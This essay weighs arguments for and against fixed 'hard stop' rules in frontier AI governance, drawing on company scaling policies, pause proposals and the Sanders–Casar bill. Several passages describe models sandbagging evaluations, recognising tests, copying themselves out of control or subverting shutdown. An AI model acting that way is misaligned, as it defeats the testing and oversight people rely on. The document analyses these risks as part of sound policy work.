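# Are hard stops too brittle for governing frontier AI?

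## What a hard stop is and how one is built

Since 2023, companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) have published rules for what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. The strictest of these rules is a hard stop, which is set in advance and forbids a step such as training, internal use or release once a stated condition holds, without anyone weighing the particular case. Critics call hard stops too brittle for governing frontier AI because nobody writing the rule can foresee how models will develop or what people will do with them. They expect both false stops, which halt a model that was safe enough, and missed stops, which fail to halt one that was not. Supporters think a rule that leaves room for judgement will fail to hold a company back just when it most wants to go ahead. Who is right depends partly on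 how the rule works.

### The parts of a hard stop

A complete hard stop has five parts. The trigger is the measurable condition that activates the stop, and the measurement is the procedure for finding out whether that condition holds. The forbidden step is what the developer may no longer do once the stop is active. The fourth part is the person or body that decides whether the trigger has been met, and the fifth is the condition for resuming. If a rule leaves out any of these, somebody will have to improvise it later, which brings back case-by-case weighing.

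Measurement usually means an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A quick test can underestimate a model, which may do far better with different prompts, extra training or access to tools. The model may also fail only because its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators therefore try to draw out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation. A safeguard lowers risk at a given level of capability. Examples include answer filters, monitoring, access limits and security for the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could run and retrain).

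A model's capability is what it can do, while its risk is the likelihood and scale of harm, which also depends on who can reach the model, what safeguards are in place and how good the world's other defences are. For example, Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop this kind of rule in 2023, writes in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that tight enough controls on DNA synthesis might keep biological weapons out of reach even for someone with expert advice. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, accepted in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that a model needing strong safeguards might later need weaker ones if biological or cyber defences improved. But it ruled out relaxing safeguards in response to a competitor's release of something equally dangerous, because it thought doing so would start a race to the bottom.

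### A biological-weapons threshold, worked through

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, is a useful example because it contains all five parts. (Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026.) Its trigger is a capability threshold, which a model reaches when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. "Significantly" is vague. Karnofsky's version of the threshold is more specific. It would be crossed if a model's advice gave a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, a greater than 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

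Measuring this directly would take an experiment that nobody can run. Determined novices would get basic equipment and the model, and would try to make and release a weapon, while a control group tried without the model. The Carnegie Endowment primer goes through the substitutes:

- Laboratory tasks that imitate the hardest steps with a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans. These are informative, but expensive and slow.
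- Trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI and advises novices over chat. They give no direct evidence about any particular model, but they show where expert help matters most, and researchers can turn the transcripts into quicker tests.
- Question sets in chemistry and biology, the most common sort of test when Karnofsky wrote.

Answering the question sets is strictly easier than guiding somebody through building a weapon, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a useful adviser to a weapon-maker. These inexpensive tests can therefore clear a model, but they can't show that it has crossed the line, because a model that does well may still be unable to give that guidance.

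Anthropic's 2025 policy puts the burden of proof on the company. It requires a full round of testing when a model is notably more capable than the last one tested, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting have accumulated. Testers use versions of the model without safety training, and they assume that jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's restrictions) and theft of the weights can happen. If Anthropic cannot then show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it, which can happen well before anyone has shown that the capability exists.

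A model in training can also cross the line between two tests. The 2023 policy addressed this with a buffer measured in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance without later improvements in technique. Anthropic aimed to set its tests so that a model would fail at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger, and to test at every fourfold increase. Suppose that danger begins at level *C*. In the worst case, a model passes a test just below *C*/6. It then fails its next test at about 4 × *C*/6, or two-thirds of *C*, which is still short of the danger level by a factor of 1.5. That margin lets training continue while the testers finish their work. This calculation holds only if dangerous ability grows fairly smoothly with effective compute and the testers have put the line in roughly the right place.

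Under the 2025 version of the rule, a model over the weapons threshold needs "AI Safety Level 3" safeguards. One set must withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and another must protect the weights from most attackers outside governments. If Anthropic cannot put these in place immediately, it may use interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking answers on certain subjects. If it cannot do that either, it must replace the model with a less capable one or, if the security falls short, delete the weights. It must also pause training of any model of equal or greater capability until the security is ready. Because the pause depends only on security, a developer with strong security but weak safeguards against misuse could keep training under this rule, though it could not release the result.

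Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the company has shown that the model is below the threshold and, later, whether the safeguards are good enough. If they decide to go ahead, they must first share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies. No outsider has a veto. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) objects to this feature of company policies in general. It argues that governments, academics and civil society should help set the thresholds as well as check them, as happens with food and medicines.

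The model may return, and training may resume, once the missing safeguards are in place and the same two officers accept the evidence for them. Under the 2023 version, if a model triggered a test that closer analysis showed to be too cautious, Anthropic would write a better test, amend the policy and continue. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Karnofsky suggests a broader "escape clause" for voluntary promises, which would release a company if a rival outside the scheme came close to building more capable models. Each exception is reasonable on its own, but both require someone to make a judgement, which the rule was meant to avoid.

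### Other triggers, other steps

Capability is only one possible trigger. A rule can also use the amount of computing power that goes into training, which is easy to apply because a developer knows it before the model is finished. But computing power is a rough guide to danger, and Newman and colleagues note that such thresholds are common in policy frameworks despite significant limitations. A third option is estimated risk. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories go ahead only if they judge the risks from a model acceptable. Risk is closest to what people care about, but someone has to estimate it, taking safeguards into account, before the rule can be applied.

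The last kind of trigger is an incident, or the discovery that an earlier assessment was wrong. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model already in use turned out to have dangerous abilities that testers had failed to draw out, the company would stop supplying it to new customers and look for serious risks among existing ones. An incident trigger doesn't require a forecast, but it takes effect only after the model is in use.

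Which step the rule forbids matters as much. A stop on release limits misuse by keeping a model from outside users, but it doesn't address theft or a model escaping human control inside the company. Internal deployment, where a developer uses a model for its own work before or without releasing it, can carry both of those risks, and a rule that covers only release doesn't restrict it. A stop on training covers the most, since it prevents the more capable model from being created.

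Most company policies contain conditional halts, in which the developer waits until its safeguards are adequate before it builds or releases a more capable model. A ceiling is stricter because it limits capability until someone reaches a named safety milestone, however good the safeguards are. An outright ban has no condition for resuming. In practice, a conditional halt can turn into a ceiling. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development at its "Critical" level until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. While nobody knows what those safeguards are, the halt has no end date.

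### From one company's policy to twelve

The idea took shape in 2023 at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals. Anthropic published the first policy of the kind on 19 September that year. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) followed a week later and asked developers to state which observations would make further scaling unsafe and what protections they would need. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, described the company's commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment as perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy. Some people in the field liked the approach because it was definite. The essay *RSPs are pauses done right* called it "evaluation-gated scaling" and contrasted it with general campaigning for a pause, which the essay criticised as lacking a coherent policy.

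The term "if-then commitment" came into common use in 2024. According to *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and many others recommended such commitments in a policy paper in the journal *Science*. Karnofsky's September 2024 primer described the full form as a commitment that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will, if necessary, delay deployment or development until they are. He saw this as a compromise in which people who expected dangerous capabilities soon would get safeguards soon, while people who thought them remote would be agreeing to little more than some testing. He also called the work "experimenting and prototyping", and warned that voluntary promises would not hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long.

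In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set beforehand. METR first compared the detailed policies in August 2024, when there were three. By December 2025 there were twelve, and lawmakers had adopted the approach too. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in the European code, in California and New York statutes that require large developers to publish and follow such a framework, and in a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. California lets developers set their own thresholds. In the Shanghai framework, "yellow lines" give early warning, and crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on development or release.

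### What the halting clauses promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the latest edition of that comparison and quotes the clauses side by side. METR finds conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. Six policies have both, and only Cohere's has neither.

| Developer | Condition | What halts |
|---|---|---|
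| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Level 3 safeguards, or interim equivalents, missing | Deployment; training of comparable models |
| OpenAI | "High" capability without sufficient safeguards; "Critical" capability | Deployment at High; development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Risk above an "acceptable" level | Deployment and development |
| Meta | High risk; critical risk that Meta cannot mitigate | Release at high; development at critical |
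| Microsoft | A risk that Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate | Deployment and development |
| G42 | Required safeguards or security out of reach | Deployment, or capability development |
| Amazon | Critical capability that safeguards fail to contain | Deployment |
| xAI | Answers to 1 in 20 or more restricted biology and chemistry queries; dishonesty in half or more of cases on a benchmark called MASK | Deployment |
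| Magic | Over 50% on a coding benchmark before danger tests are ready | Development |
| Naver | Safeguards not proven effective | Deployment |
| NVIDIA | "When necessary" | Development |

Few of these are hard stops in the strict sense. NVIDIA's clause has no trigger. Google DeepMind's examples of what would make a risk acceptable include a finding that the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on deployment and may accept any remaining risk. Microsoft's wording is firm about the halt but lets Microsoft decide what counts as sufficient. Only Magic and xAI give numbers, and these measure things that are easy to count: coding scores, refusals, and answers on an honesty test. METR's tally records whether a policy contains a halting clause, so it counts vague and strict clauses equally. It also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

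The argument over hard stops turns on four questions, and the weapons example raises all of them:

- Can evaluations give a verdict in time, when the informative experiments are slow and the quick tests can only clear a model?
- Can one line catch capabilities that arrive unevenly, when a buffer like Anthropic's assumes fairly smooth growth?
- Does the danger lie in the model, where a capability test looks for it, or in who uses it and with what tools and safeguards?
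- When a halt would be expensive, can the public trust the judgement of the people in charge, or does it take a rule that leaves them no choice?

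## The case for stops fixed in advance

Supporters of hard stops generally accept that a rule written today will sometimes misfire, but they think the alternatives are worse. They have several separate reasons, so someone who finds talk of human extinction far-fetched might still agree with them about how companies treat inconvenient promises.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Most industries learned about safety from their accidents. Carmakers mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt, and society could tolerate that because a car crash kills a limited number of people. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that frontier AI is different because the worst outcome of the research is extinction, so there may be no chance to tighten the rules after the first disaster. They write in their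 own names in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task.

Less extreme changes can be permanent too. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. It rates the release of autonomous AI models as almost impossible to undo. It says recovery would be difficult if training spread across many scattered sites or if governments lost track of new chip production. A government that waits for clear evidence of danger may therefore be unable to act once it has that evidence.

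This is also why some supporters want the stop to apply to training. In a podcast episode on ways to slow AI, made for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez (2026) points out that capability thresholds usually take effect when a model is already close to dangerous, which is too late to rule out theft or escape.

### Promising before the pressure comes

A developer deciding whether to halt a finished model has already spent the money to build it, and its rivals are close behind. Rodriguez describes this as a trap, because every week that one company holds back, another can release something better and win over customers, investors and researchers. Even if all of them believe that a slowdown would make AI safer, none wants to go first.

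She expects that stopping later will set a company back more than stopping now. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. But if a competitor had AI that could do all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies running around the clock, it might make several months' progress during the same pause. A promise to stop is therefore easier to make now than it will be to keep later, which is the usual reason to make a promise binding.

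Developers' own policies partly support this. Anthropic's original policy committed it to managing its finances so it could afford a pause. Collman and colleagues found that Anthropic had removed this commitment by March 2025, and that none of the other four companies they reviewed had ever promised anything similar. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These examples show that companies keep the option to change their commitments, but not that they would have stopped under a stricter promise, since a company can rewrite a strict promise as easily as a loose one.

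The argument therefore leads towards law. In September 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office published *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which quoted earlier pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt under certain conditions and presented a ban as a way to hold the companies to those pledges.

### A line that others can check

To find out whether a company weighed its risks properly, an outsider has to reconstruct the company's reasoning. Checking whether the company trained a model on more than a permitted number of chips is much easier. The difference matters most between rivals, because neither will stop unless it can see that the other has stopped.

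Computing hardware is the obvious thing to check. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the chips. There are few enough factories that inspectors could watch them, and in the worst case governments could shut them down. *The Closing Window* rates finding chips that manufacturers have already sold as considerably harder than tracking new production.

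Where to set the limit depends partly on how long it takes to catch a violation. *AI breakout time* borrows an idea from nuclear arms control and proposes setting the limit so far below the danger level that even a skilled team breaking the agreement would need a long time to reach that level. The higher the limit, the less time other countries have to notice and respond. Such a rule deliberately halts some harmless models, because the gap between them and the dangerous ones gives inspectors time.

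AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* sets out another option besides chips, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier companies with read-only access to messages, code and records of computer use. Its proponents think inspectors could verify quite detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. That would let governments set limits closer to the actual danger, though each would have to admit the other's inspectors to some of its most secretive companies.

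### Giving developers a reason to finish the safety work

If a halt lasts until certain safeguards are ready, a developer can shorten it by preparing them early. Rodriguez compares this to a builder who has to prove that a skyscraper is sound before adding more floors. A builder who already has the proof hardly waits. *Coordinated Pausing* applies the idea to a whole industry. When one developer discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability, all of them would pause certain work until they had analysed it and put adequate precautions in place. Every company would then have an interest in solving a problem found at any one of them.

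Some evidence suggests that developers use delays in this way. In 2026 OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, also for security and alignment work, as Common Dreams (2026) reported. Both companies chose to delay, so these cases are weak evidence about what a fixed deadline would do. A company facing a legal deadline might do the safety work, or it might focus on passing whatever test ends the halt.

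### When uncertainty is a reason to halt

Critics who call hard stops brittle argue that if nobody can measure a model reliably, a rule tied to the measurement will halt the wrong models. Collman and colleagues agree that the tests are unreliable but draw the opposite conclusion.

They point out that test results give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Testers may fail to draw out a model's full abilities, and a highly capable model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This becomes more likely after a sudden jump in ability, when the test matters most. Developers' lists of dangerous capabilities also contain only what somebody has thought of. For instance, deep practical knowledge of biology could be enough to make engineered pathogens possible, but so could a strong general ability to learn new skills, or very good long-term planning. Test results that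 show no dangerous capabilities therefore still leave an unknown amount of risk, and Collman and colleagues found no process for estimating it in any of the five company policies they reviewed.

They also object to the way companies treat errors. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the company could investigate an alarming result and overrule it, but it had no way to discover a dangerous ability that its tests had missed. If a company corrects only the false alarms, its rule gets looser with each correction. Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk, including the risk from threats that nobody has identified, and to say how much they are willing to accept. They note that NASA publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would consider halting. A developer should stop if its estimated risk exceeds the expected benefit.

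Uncertainty about a model's risk can favour a halt. Suppose that a halt does harm *C*, a catastrophe does harm *D*, and the halt removes a probability *p* of catastrophe. Halting is worthwhile when *p* × *D* is greater than *C*. If the catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as the delay, removing anything more than a 0.1 percent chance of it is enough. Suppose also that a developer is 90 percent sure that the next model carries a risk of only 0.01 percent, but sees a 10 percent chance that they have misunderstood the model and the risk is 5 percent. The average risk is about 0.5 percent, five times the level that justifies a halt, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the developer is wrong. These numbers are only an illustration, but a person who thinks a model is probably safe can still have good reason to stop.

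A brittle rule that often halted safe models would have a drawback, but on the thousand-to-one assumption it would still be worth having if it caused hundreds of false stops for every catastrophe it prevented. A missed stop would be far worse than a false one, and weak tests make missed stops more likely.

But the argument works only if the harm from delay is limited and the halt removes the risk rather than postponing it. If delay could allow a dictatorship to build superintelligence first, then *C* also has a small chance of being enormous, and uncertainty no longer favours either side. Collman and colleagues believe that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence with today's understanding, so the calculation is easy for them. For someone with a lower estimate, the answer depends heavily on how bad a delay would be. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports stopping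 by default until someone has shown that it is safe to continue, but doesn't settle what the trigger should be.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department was running and had set clear rules. After that, developers of the most advanced systems would need federal approval before deploying them, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

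Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting a shutdown command, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would seek agreements with other countries and use export controls to prevent anyone else from building superintelligence.

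The bill's sponsors have already had to revise their definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, included any AI that matched or exceeded human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Existing models arguably meet that description. By the time the bill was introduced, according to the release in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the AI had to exceed human performance across most domains, or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Somebody would still have to decide whether a given model met this definition, and no laboratory can safely test whether a model could overthrow a government. The permanent ban therefore depends on an especially difficult judgement about capability. The temporary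 pause avoids this because it would apply to all advanced development at once. It would need only a workable definition of "advanced", which lawmakers could base on computing power.

A few employees of the leading companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Its prospects in the Republican-controlled Congress looked poor when Sanders and Casar introduced it. The day before, President Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported.

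### Calls for international red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. A month later, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quoted their statement in the draft of a separate bill on data centres.

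Neither of these calls is a complete hard stop, because both leave governments to decide who would measure a violation and what would follow. Some of the proposed limits depend on evaluations more than others. A rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons concerns a use, so an inspector can check it by finding out who gives the order, but a rule against superintelligence requires some way to recognise one before it is finished. The Hinton and Bengio statement also sets an unusual condition for lifting its ban, since test results could meet it only by convincing scientists and the public.

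### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a plan to build the stop into hardware. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarised it in an article for Project Syndicate, which also appeared in Mint and in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Governments would halt production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories could still make chips for inference (running a finished model to answer questions), but their design would make them impractical for training. Some might have the structure and weights of one approved model built in.

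The pause would begin when the United States and China agreed to it, regardless of what models could do at the time. It could last ten years or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Governments would register existing training chips, check that nobody was using them for training, and phase them out as the new kind became available. Scientists might keep some for declared research at internationally governed sites.

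Enforcement relies on the narrow supply chain and on the scale of any serious violation. In *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician Fithian told Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Anyone secretly training a more powerful model would have to hide an effort of that size for months while pretending to use the chips for something else. Buying expensive equipment also leaves sales and tax records. A person training a small model on one computer could escape notice, but would not advance the frontier.

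Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the plan could fail if governments lose patience or miss too many existing chips. Better training methods would also make cheating easier to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* identifies a related problem with chip production. A factory for frontier chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret. If efficiency gains make less powerful chips dangerous, governments would have to lower the limit, and a secret factory would become feasible.

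### Which stops need no capability test

Other proposals also restrict what goes into AI development. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would block construction and upgrades at AI data centres. It covers sites used for AI at scale, and some others that exceed 20 megawatts, according to LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026). One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to make companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, which would leave none for training. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI proposes a treaty under which an international body would enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict some research. Penalties could range from sanctions to the destruction of infrastructure.

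| Proposal | What starts the stop | What ends it | Capability test needed to start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar: ban | A system that meets the definition of superintelligence | Nothing | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar: pause | The law taking effect | A working department with rules and model reviews | No |
| Hinton and Bengio statement | Work on superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Yes, or another way to recognise it |
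| Hardwired pause | Agreement between the US and China | About ten years or more | No |
| Data-centre moratorium | The law taking effect | A law that expressly ends it | No |
| All computing power to customers | A government order | Rules that allow training to resume | No |

Under the proposals that need no test, slow evaluations can't delay the stop, and neither can a model that hides its abilities. This answers an important part of the brittleness objection. But these stops are imprecise, because computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Rodriguez also warns that researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. She gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose 2025 model rivalled the best American ones but reportedly used a fraction of the computing power.

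The need for testing also tends to return when the stop ends. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the new department would have to review models before allowing their release. Under the hardwired pause, somebody would have to approve the models that the new chips run. Delay gives evaluators time to improve their methods, but those methods would still have to work eventually.

### Delay, rivals and lost benefits

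Share prices give some indication of what investors think a slowdown would cost. On 14 September 2026, after Amodei and other executives called for one, Nvidia's shares fell 3 percent and Intel's 6 percent (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). An analyst at SemiAnalysis expected little effect on growth, because companies could keep selling their current models. Defenders of a pause make the same point. Rodriguez says people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as they do now, and that today's models could still transform science and medicine. The hardwired pause would still be much harder on chipmakers, because it would end production of the kind of chip Nvidia makes for the largest AI data centres.

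In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether even a milder slowdown would do more good than harm. They worry that governments would regulate badly, and they prefer measures with few downsides if the danger never appears. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that a pause could also turn today's frontier developers into privileged monopolists unless regulators prevented it.

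A pause could also increase the danger it was meant to reduce, because computing power might build up during it and developers might then race ahead when it ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines this with a mathematical model. It distinguishes the risk of keeping an AI model of a given capability in existence, which adds up month by month, from the risk of moving to a more capable one. If computing power stays constant and nobody learns anything during the pause, stopping for δ months at a monthly hazard of *w* adds δ*w* to the total risk. But if computing power keeps growing, the developer can catch up afterwards and spend less time at the more dangerous levels.

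In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the beginning adds 0.028 to the total hazard, because the first model is fairly safe to keep, and removes 0.201 later. The benefit shrinks the later the pause begins, and a pause that begins after about month 13 increases the total hazard. This supports early stops over thresholds that take effect only near the danger level. But the scenario assumes that the risk of each advance grows no faster than the speed of development. If rushing is more dangerous than that, catching up after the pause could cancel the benefit. The hardwired pause would limit the build-up of hardware, since the chips best suited to a race would be disappearing, but researchers could still devise better training methods.

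Rivals abroad are a bigger difficulty. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese AI six to seven months behind the American frontier. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American labs closely, for example by training on their models' outputs or adopting methods they have already proved. A slowdown in the United States would therefore slow China too. The analysis concludes that limits on American computing power or automated research would probably shrink the American lead without ending it. That is reassuring about a moderate slowdown, but a lead of months could not survive a ten-year halt by one country. Holliday told Nautilus that his team studied only a plan in which both countries want to pause if each can verify that the other is pausing too. He thought the United States might pause alone for a while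 to interest China in an agreement. The team argues that both governments would be playing a repeated game, in which cheating could bring a short-term gain but a larger loss once the agreement collapsed.

Amodei rejects a full stop. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that refusing to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and said he thinks it is possible to build AI safely. He would rather slow development through legislation. In terms of the earlier calculation, he thinks delay does great harm and careful developers can make the risk of catastrophe very small.

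Defenders answer objections about feasibility better than objections about lost benefits. The hardwired pause at least shows how two governments that wanted to stop could check on each other, and a joint stop would bind China as well. Holliday thinks finding the political will may be the hardest part. But if Amodei is right about medicine, a ten-year halt would leave some people without cures they would otherwise have had, and access to today's models would not fully make up for that. Defenders have to argue that the risk is large enough to justify this loss.

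Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone is in a position to know whether AI can be built safely. Responding to Amodei's November essay, they argued that scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. They warned that approving models one by one could give companies official permission to continue dangerously. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he named no observation that would change the company's mind, so nobody outside it could tell when it should stop.

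## The case that fixed stops are too brittle

Amodei's promise to stop has no stated condition, and a hard stop would supply one. Critics reply that nobody knows enough to choose the right condition, and that one chosen today will probably be wrong by the time a model meets it. Some of these critics are as worried about AI as supporters of hard stops are, and at least one helped design the original rules.

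### The argument step by step

The objection has three premises:

1. Evaluations lag. Developers often have a new model before testers have reached a verdict on the last one.
2. Capabilities arrive unevenly. A model can gain one dangerous ability long before others, or gain it suddenly.
3. Risk depends on deployment. How dangerous a model is depends on its safeguards, its tools and who can reach it.

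The critics conclude that a line fixed in advance will often halt the wrong model or miss the right one.

Slow testing causes missed stops if a developer may continue until a test shows danger, and false stops if it must wait until tests show safety. Measurements can also trail a developer's own expectations. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to the company's prospectus, filed on 10 November, that declared this threshold met. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on anything it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had judged that model to be below the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that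 both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. But a rule triggered only by a model failing a test would not yet have taken effect.

A fixed stop has to treat some ability as a sign of danger, but because AI capabilities are uneven, a model may acquire that ability while it is still fairly harmless. Anthropic's original policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could replicate and adapt by itself. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more testing, because it had decided that a model at that level did not need the stronger safeguards. It said it had chosen the trigger partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

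A model may also become dangerous in a way that no trigger covers. Company policies sort dangers into separate categories. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that they have no explicit triggers for cases such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself, or a cyberattack that ends up compromising safety procedures in a biology laboratory. A sudden gain in ability could defeat even a well-chosen trigger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of the company's argument that its models are safe.

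The third premise is close to Amodei's own view that the odds of an AI disaster aren't fixed. Amodei gives the example of biological weapons, where he thinks the danger from a model varies with its developer's safeguards and testing. A limit based only on capability leaves these factors out, so it could halt a powerful model that only vetted scientists could use while allowing a slightly weaker one that anybody could download. Conditional halts avoid part of the problem, but they require somebody to judge the safeguards.

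These premises apply mainly to stops that depend on capability tests. A limit on computing power can take effect without waiting for an evaluation, but it doesn't show who will use the model.

### What "brittle" means

"Brittle" has a more precise meaning in research on policy under deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on how likely different outcomes are. Mengesha, who applies this research to frontier AI, describes the traditional approach as "predict-then-act". Policymakers forecast what will happen and choose a policy to suit the forecast. Under deep uncertainty, this produces brittle policies, which can fail because people never agree on a forecast and nothing happens. People may also adopt a policy too confidently, and the forecast turns out to be wrong.

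A brittle rule is worse than an unreliable one because nobody knows its error rate in advance. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone burns toast is unreliable, but its owner knows roughly how often this happens and can decide that the alarm is still worth having. A brittle test might catch four in five dangerous models this year. If next year's models can recognise the test and do badly on purpose, it might catch only one in five, and the results would look just as reassuring.

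The remedy in this research is more planning, rather than leaving each decision to the people in charge. One method, robust decision making, tests possible policies against hundreds of plausible futures to find where each would fail, so that policymakers can prepare adjustments ahead of time. Mengesha approves of the firm commitments to halt in company policies and wants more commitments of the same general kind. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file if-then plans with a public authority for a range of emergencies.

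On this definition, a hard stop doesn't have to be brittle. If unnecessary halts did little harm, a rule that halted too often would still do reasonably well in most futures. Discretion can be brittle too, because an executive who decides case by case relies on the same weak tests. Discretion helps only when the people in charge notice something the rule's writers didn't foresee and respond to it sensibly.

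### Anthropic's experience with its own rule

Anthropic has given the fullest account of these problems of any developer that tried to follow such a rule. It began loosening the rule in October 2024, a year after publishing it. It stopped specifying its tests in advance because tests fixed in advance might miss emerging risks or be too conservative. Its most accurate tests were also changing too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

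The company gave up the sixfold safety buffer at the same time, because it no longer thought the science was mature enough to say how large the gap between a model and the danger level should be. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. It considered this a minimal risk while capabilities were growing fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need numerical predictions later. Losing the buffer matters most if capabilities start to grow in sudden jumps.

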